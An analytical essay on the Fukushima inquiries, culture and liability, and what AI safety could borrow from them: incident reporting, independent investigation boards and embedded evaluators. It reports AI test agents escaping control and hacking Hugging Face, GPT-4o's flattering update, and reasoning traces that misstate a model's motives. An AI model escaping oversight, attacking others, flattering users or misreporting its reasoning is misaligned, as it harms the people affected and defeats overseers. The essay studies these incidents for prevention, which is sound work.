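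The phrase "Made in Japan" is not in the Japanese edition. *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* (Ikeda, 2012) translates the corresponding passage, in which Kurokawa traced the accident to Japan's decades of rapid growth. He blamed regulatory capture, nearly fifty years of one-party rule, and a system of lifetime employment and promotion by age, which Japanese people had come to regard as normal. This explanation is partly cultural but mostly institutional.

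Scholars of Japan argued about the discrepancy on a mailing list. Nitta (2012), in *Re: Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, looked through parts of the main report and found a good analysis of institutions, with none of the chairman's cultural determinism. Okumura (2012) pointed out that the commission as a whole had not signed the foreword. "Made in Japan" is therefore best read as Kurokawa's opinion rather than a finding of the commission.

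One can set out his argument like this:

1. Japanese people tend to defer to authority, stick to agreed plans and put their group first.
2. These habits stopped people at TEPCO and the regulators from challenging unsafe assumptions.
3. Other Japanese people in the same jobs would have had the same habits.
4. Therefore the fundamental cause was the culture, and different people would probably have done no better.

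Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, attacked this cultural explanation in the Financial Times. "If culture explains behavior, then no one has to take responsibility," he wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Japan nuke probe head defends report*. Curtis thought people's choices were what mattered, whatever their culture. He also asked how a supposedly obedient people could have produced a report that attacked authority so fiercely. He saw the same habit of putting the organisation first in the American financial crisis after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

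The comparison with Lehman is the strongest of these points because it suggests that the habits in the first premise are not particularly Japanese. Ikeda made a similar point about capture, noting that American power companies lobby even harder. The argument about obedience is weaker, since a tendency can be real and still have exceptions. Slater (2012) complained on the mailing list of a "conceptual muddle" about culture as a moral excuse. Explaining why managers ignored a warning does not excuse them, but Kurokawa encouraged this confusion by saying that anyone else would probably have done the same.

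Some people with direct experience partly agreed with him. In *My time in Japan's closed nuclear village*, Clark (2012) recalled three years as a foreign member of Japan's nuclear safety committees. Members repeatedly heard that countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union lacked Japan's thoroughness. Clark called this complacency "appalling".

Kurokawa stood by his words, telling the Associated Press that he had wanted to reach a global audience and had made similar points elsewhere in the Japanese report. He said that nobody in Japan takes responsibility, even those whose position requires it, and called this "unique to Japan". Here he repeated the first premise but did not answer Curtis. In a later article, Kurokawa and Meshkati (2021) wrote that weak regulation and poor safety culture were "far from unique to Japan", although they still thought TEPCO's culture reflected a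 Japanese mindset.

### Onagawa and Fukushima Daini

The third premise can be roughly tested, because the tsunami also hit other plants with Japanese managers. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi. It had reactors of the same type and vintage and the same weak regulator, but it shut down safely. Kurokawa and Meshkati credit the safety culture of its owner, which studied earthquakes and tsunamis elsewhere and kept improving its defences. On this account, other Japanese managers in much the same position did better.

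Luck also helped Onagawa avoid a major accident. The Kurokawa Commission called it a "lucky coincidence" that Onagawa and another plant, Tokai Daini, escaped one, because it thought neither had prepared properly for a tsunami. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, to a little under 14 metres above sea level, and the wave reached about 13 metres. Tohoku Electric deserves credit for building on high ground, but a slightly larger wave could have changed the outcome.

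Fukushima Daini is an even closer comparison because TEPCO ran both it and Daiichi. Daini still had external power, so its survival does not prove that its staff worked in a better culture. But it does show that neither Japanese culture nor TEPCO's was enough on its own to cause a meltdown when a tsunami came.

Daiichi also had some luck. The Kurokawa Commission noted that a cooling system at Unit 2 ran for many hours and that a panel fell out of a building and released pressure. It thought Units 2 and 3 would have been in even more danger otherwise.

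National culture may have had some influence, but these cases suggest that it is more useful to look at particular companies and agencies, as the National Research Council did. It found that TEPCO and its regulators had committed to safety culture on paper but were deficient in practice. It cited TEPCO's admission that it had falsified reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. The Council also thought the new regulator was unlikely to be effective unless it practised good safety culture itself.

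The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Country-Specific Safety Culture Forum* (2024) is the most detailed later study of the role of national culture. Its team gathered the views of 368 people from the regulator, a fuel reprocessing company and all 11 of Japan's nuclear plant operators, then held a two-day forum in Tokyo in December 2023. The report identified 11 national traits, several of them similar to those in the Kurokawa report, including obedience to superiors, peer pressure and reluctance to speak out.

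But the agency treats these traits as both strengths and weaknesses. For example, diligence (*majime*) makes people respect rules, but can also make them apply rules without question. The agency says no national culture is better than another for nuclear safety, and cites research in which managers' perceived commitment to safety had a greater effect than national culture. The agency's evidence is mostly Japanese nuclear workers' opinions of themselves, so it can't show how much these traits contributed to the accident.

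### Blame after the inquiries

Operators also told the agency that they intended to stop blaming individuals for mistakes, which some had done in the past. Both inquiries had tried to avoid blaming individuals. Kurokawa wrote that the goal was to learn, and told the Associated Press that his commission had deliberately named no culprits.

The case of Masao Yoshida, the superintendent of Fukushima Daiichi, shows how hard it is to keep testimony separate from blame. He gave the Hatamura Committee many hours of interviews and asked in writing that they not be made public, because he feared his memory was unreliable. He died in 2013. In May 2014 the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, used a leaked transcript to report that 90% of the workers had left the plant in defiance of his orders. The government published the testimony that September, and the newspaper retracted the story the same day.

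Publication cleared the workers of a false accusation and gave researchers an important record. The think tank behind the ten-year investigation published a book about the testimony in 2015, as Funabashi mentions in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. However, witnesses at a future inquiry might speak less freely because the government overrode Yoshida's wishes. Sealing the Kurokawa Commission's records, by contrast, has protected witnesses but kept evidence from the regulator. An inquiry could avoid some of these problems by agreeing with each witness at the start who may read the interview, and when.

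Curtis's worry that nobody would take responsibility looks reasonable, since the courts have convicted no one. But the inquiries did not block prosecution. Japanese media reported that prosecutors waited for the Kurokawa report before deciding whether to investigate, and Kurokawa said that it gave them plenty of dates and circumstances to check. DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* reports that the prosecutors then twice declined to bring charges, citing insufficient evidence. Court-appointed lawyers took up the case instead.

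They charged three former TEPCO executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly evacuees (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court agreed in January 2023. One of them, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, finding that they could not have foreseen so large a tsunami. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda (2025) thought the decision was to be expected given earlier case law on negligence.

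TEPCO's shareholders at first won a civil suit against four former executives, whom the Tokyo District Court ordered in July 2022 to pay 13.3 trillion yen. This is thought to be the largest award in any Japanese civil suit (Taipei Times, 2025). The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling on 6 June 2025, again finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. The case then went to the Supreme Court, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*.

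These rulings are harder to reconcile with Kurokawa's report than with Hatamura's. Kurokawa wrote that the accident "could and should have been foreseen", but the courts repeatedly found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. Hatamura's inverse planning does not depend on foreseeing the cause of an accident.

The government has also avoided liability. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to compensate evacuees in four group lawsuits, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) records that the same court made eight more High Court judgments in evacuees' cases final on 22 January 2026. One was a 2024 ruling by the Tokyo High Court, whose summary says the judges could not find that the accident would have been avoided if the minister had used his powers to order protection against a tsunami.

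The ruling poses a problem for the capture theory, which suggests that a stronger regulator would have made the difference. But the ruling was about tsunami defences, and the Kurokawa Commission criticised NISA for more than those. Rules requiring operators to plan and train for a long station blackout might have limited the damage even if the tsunami had still flooded the plant.

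## What AI safety has taken from Fukushima, and what it could take

AI safety researchers, who try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, often cite nuclear accidents but appear to have made almost no direct use of Hatamura's work. None of the field's well-known papers seems to cite him, his committee or failure studies, although a less prominent one, perhaps in Japanese, may.

The closest work is in ordinary computing. *Supporting Reuse of Knowledge of Failures*, a 2010 paper about a web-based system for sharing and finding expert knowledge, cites Hatamura's database as one attempt to organise past failures for people assessing new technology.

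Bando and Tanaka (2021), in *Attempt to Predict Failure Case Classification in a Failure Database*, trained neural networks to sort 2,585 failures in Japanese communication networks and financial systems. They do not cite Hatamura, but their work and his database both need several people to classify cases the same way. Their best neural network chose the right detailed category for 92.4% of 200 test cases. But most of the categories describe what users experienced, such as a suspended service or a data leak. Hatamura also wanted to classify causes, which nobody can observe directly, so a machine might do much worse with his mandalas.

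### Fukushima in writing on AI

AI safety has drawn on Fukushima mostly through the idea of safety culture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) lists the traits of a strong safety culture, including open discussion of risks without fear of retribution, and cites the National Research Council's Fukushima report for them. It doesn't describe the accident, and instead uses the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a Soviet anthrax leak as examples. It also recommends that regulators have independent staff and not rely on large companies for expertise. Both Fukushima inquiries reached much the same view, but the paper doesn't make the connection.

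*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting nuclear sites and reviewing their documents. It cites researchers who want audits of AI developers to cover safety culture too.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but does not discuss Fukushima. Most of the works concern weapons, treaties and wartime secrecy. Only a fairly new group of works, on safety regulation within countries, looks at how governments regulate nuclear power. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

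*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions Fukushima once, in a list of disasters whose risks were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". That description is a little too strong for Fukushima, since seismologists had disagreed about the danger of a large tsunami there. The paper's detailed lessons come from other cases, including Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

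In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) study how organisations come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing bad has happened yet. At NASA, for example, each shuttle that returned safely with eroded seals made the next launch easier to approve. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX as cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and they do not use Fukushima.

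Fukushima would have met that standard and added a different kind of failure. TEPCO's managers set aside a calculation about an event that nobody had seen at the site; they had not grown used to a series of small floods. Warnings about catastrophic AI risks also often come from arguments and tests rather than past disasters.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) makes the most specific use of the accident. It points out that engineers chose the height of the seawall, the position of the emergency generators and the design of the containment before construction began. All of these choices later made the accident worse.

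### Reporting an incident and investigating it

AI has a public record of failures, modelled on aviation's. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, with more than 1,000 reports, because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. The database covers much more than faulty models. By September 2026 it had reached incident number 1,677, which concerns alleged air pollution from gas turbines at an xAI data centre.

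Aviation databases contain investigators' findings, while the AI database relies heavily on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites several critics who think media reports usually lack the technical detail needed to learn from a failure. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) try to compensate for the missing detail. They start with the system's goal, which is nearly always public, then identify its technology where they can, and then ask experts to infer the likely technical causes. Hatamura wanted investigators to verify such guesses, but outsiders seldom have the means to do so.

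Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices for anyone designing a reporting system:

1. What policy goal it serves.
2. Who submits and who receives reports.
3. What types of incident it covers.
4. Whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses.
5. How the authorities enforce reporting.
6. Whether reporters can stay anonymous.
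7. What happens after a report.

They compare nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. An investigation belongs under the seventh choice, but American state laws on AI have concentrated on the earlier ones. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. These deadlines are suitable for raising an alarm but too short for finding out why an incident happened, since the Hatamura Committee needed seven months to produce even its interim report.

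In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows what an investigation can add. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on 26 August, although OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

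One of the groups was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused mostly on one week of the agents' activity. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they noted. This was a real outside inquiry, but far smaller than Hatamura's.

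AI companies have since given outside evaluators a more lasting presence. Anthropic (2026) announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

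These evaluators could start an inquiry quickly because they already know the company. But a Hatamura-style inquiry has to be free to investigate everyone who may have contributed to the accident, including managers, competitors and the government, and an agreed scope might not allow that. A regulator would also be a poor choice, since the inquiry may have to examine the regulator's conduct, as Hatamura's did with NISA.

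Barkett and colleagues suggest a body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents independently of the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. Such a body seems the best option for most serious incidents. Permanent investigators could secure the records within days, whereas Japan's Cabinet took more than ten weeks to set up the Hatamura Committee. For a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, a legislature could still appoint a special commission.

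The NTSB has already investigated an AI failure, the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In its 2019 report, the board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised the safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit and Arizona's weak oversight. Most AI failures do not involve a vehicle, and no comparable agency has the job of investigating them.

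An AI investigation board would need the legal power to demand records. Hatamura managed without that power, but he was investigating a national disaster that many witnesses wanted to explain. A company has less reason to cooperate when few people know that anything went wrong.

### A worked example: the over-flattering chatbot

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is an unusually frank account of a smaller failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

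The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

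The following coding is this author's own application of Hatamura's scheme, and neither he nor OpenAI has endorsed it:

| Part of the scenario | Possible coding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Insufficient analysis or research | OpenAI had not tested whether the update flattered users too much |
| Action | Incorrect reaction | Managers released the update despite the testers' unease |
| Result | Malfunction; possible damage | The chatbot did not behave as intended and could have harmed vulnerable users |
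| Background | Not in the mandalas | User approval was part of the training, and the company trusted numbers more than impressions |

The coding usefully separates the missing test from the decision to release. If OpenAI only added a test for flattery, it could make the same mistake with the next problem that testers notice but can't measure. More generally, good results on existing tests don't answer an expert concern that none of those tests covers. This lesson could also help a hospital buying a new monitoring system.

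When testers have a vague worry, a company could delay the release for a few days while they try to turn it into a test. Such worries are common, and a company that stopped for all of them would never release anything. OpenAI decided to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

The scheme also fits this case poorly. It classifies insufficient analysis as an individual's responsibility, although the gap was in the company's testing programme. It has no good category for changes that seem harmless separately but cause trouble together, a kind of failure that Leveson thinks accounts based on chains of events leave out. The evidence comes only from OpenAI, which concentrated on training and testing. An outside investigator would also want to ask about deadlines and competition.

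### Interviews without blame

No-blame interviews should work well in AI safety, because parts of the software industry already use something similar. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping its services running, which includes a "postmortem culture" of studying failures. Interviewers could ask the GPT-4o testers what they noticed and whom they told, without asking who should be fired.

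Secrecy between competitors is a bigger obstacle in AI than it was at Fukushima. An engineer may be unable to explain a failure without revealing how the company trains its models. Investigators could publish the causes and keep the technical details confidential, but someone other than the company should decide which details need protection. Investigators should also agree with each witness before the interview on who may read the transcript, to avoid repeating the dispute over Yoshida's testimony.

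A no-blame inquiry also shouldn't protect someone who deliberately uses a model to attack others. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends a "just culture", which balances learning from accidents with holding people accountable. In a case of misuse, the police could pursue the attacker while a separate inquiry asks the developer's staff why the safeguards failed.

AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators a record that, unlike a human witness's memory, does not change with hindsight. But *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what led to its answer. Investigators should therefore check the reasoning against what the agent did, much as Hatamura's interviewers compared one witness's account with another's.

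### Reproducing the failure

AI investigators could do better here than Hatamura, who never got the experiments he wanted. A developer can copy a model and run it thousands of times, which isn't possible with a reactor that has melted down and left radioactive wreckage.

Hendrycks and colleagues recount a simple case in which OpenAI researchers, while training a model to write uplifting text, accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so that training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Overnight the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. Anyone who doubted this explanation could test it by repeating the error and seeing whether the same thing happened.

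Failures are harder to reproduce once a model is in use. Developers replace models often, and a failure may depend on a user's earlier conversations, on other software or on chance. Failures involving several agents working together are harder still to reproduce. Hatamura wanted to preserve the remains of the accident "in dynamic condition", and the equivalent for AI would be a working copy of the model with its instructions, tools and logs. Developers should have to keep these after a serious incident, even if they have withdrawn the model. Investigators would also need a secure place to run the copy, particularly if the model had escaped from a test environment.

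Investigators would also need a record of human decisions. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically save every version of the code, but developers record their reasons for changing a system's goals haphazardly at best. Investigators could learn from a perfect copy of GPT-4o that it flattered people, but not why managers had approved the model.

### Preparing for the "impossible"

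Hatamura's inverse planning closely resembles the premortem, which both Kroll and colleagues and Barkett and colleagues recommend for AI safety. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains how. The main difference is that a premortem looks for causes, while inverse planning prepares for the consequences even if nobody can think of the cause. AI developers need both. To practise inverse planning, a company could assume that an agent has left its test environment and ask who would notice, who could shut it down and how to warn the victims.

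Many AI companies openly discuss catastrophe, but they may still need this advice as much as TEPCO did. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same. TEPCO's failure to act on its own tsunami estimate supports their argument.

A more serious difficulty is that AI developers have no agreed design limit. Nuclear engineers design a plant for a wave of a certain height, so they can at least say when an event exceeds it. A new AI model may have abilities that nobody planned for. Hatz describes proposals to require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. This would help only with risks that someone has thought of and can measure.

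Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse because an attacker, unlike a tsunami, looks for the weakest point in a defence. A yearly probability like the one TEPCO estimated for a tsunami means little when the threat can adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a "security mindset", which means thinking like an attacker and considering the worst case rather than the average one. Like Hatamura's committee, they leave open how much preparation is enough.

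### An independent overseer

Legislation can give an AI regulator the authority and money that the Hatamura Committee thought a regulator needed, but expertise is harder to obtain. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate advanced AI mainly by building it, so expertise builds up inside the companies and regulators fall further behind every year. Japan's nuclear regulators had a similar problem, even though nuclear technology changed far more slowly.

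Embedded evaluators are a promising answer to this, because they can learn how the newest models work before the public sees them. But they may come to depend on the company. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and Barkett and colleagues think years of trust had replaced independent checks. An important difference is that METR's staff do not work for Anthropic or OpenAI, but they still need both companies' consent.

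Governments could reduce this dependence by giving evaluators a legal right of access and letting someone other than the developer decide on redactions. Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators to be funded from outside the organisations they assess. A compulsory levy on all large developers would partly achieve this, since no single company could stop paying after a critical report.
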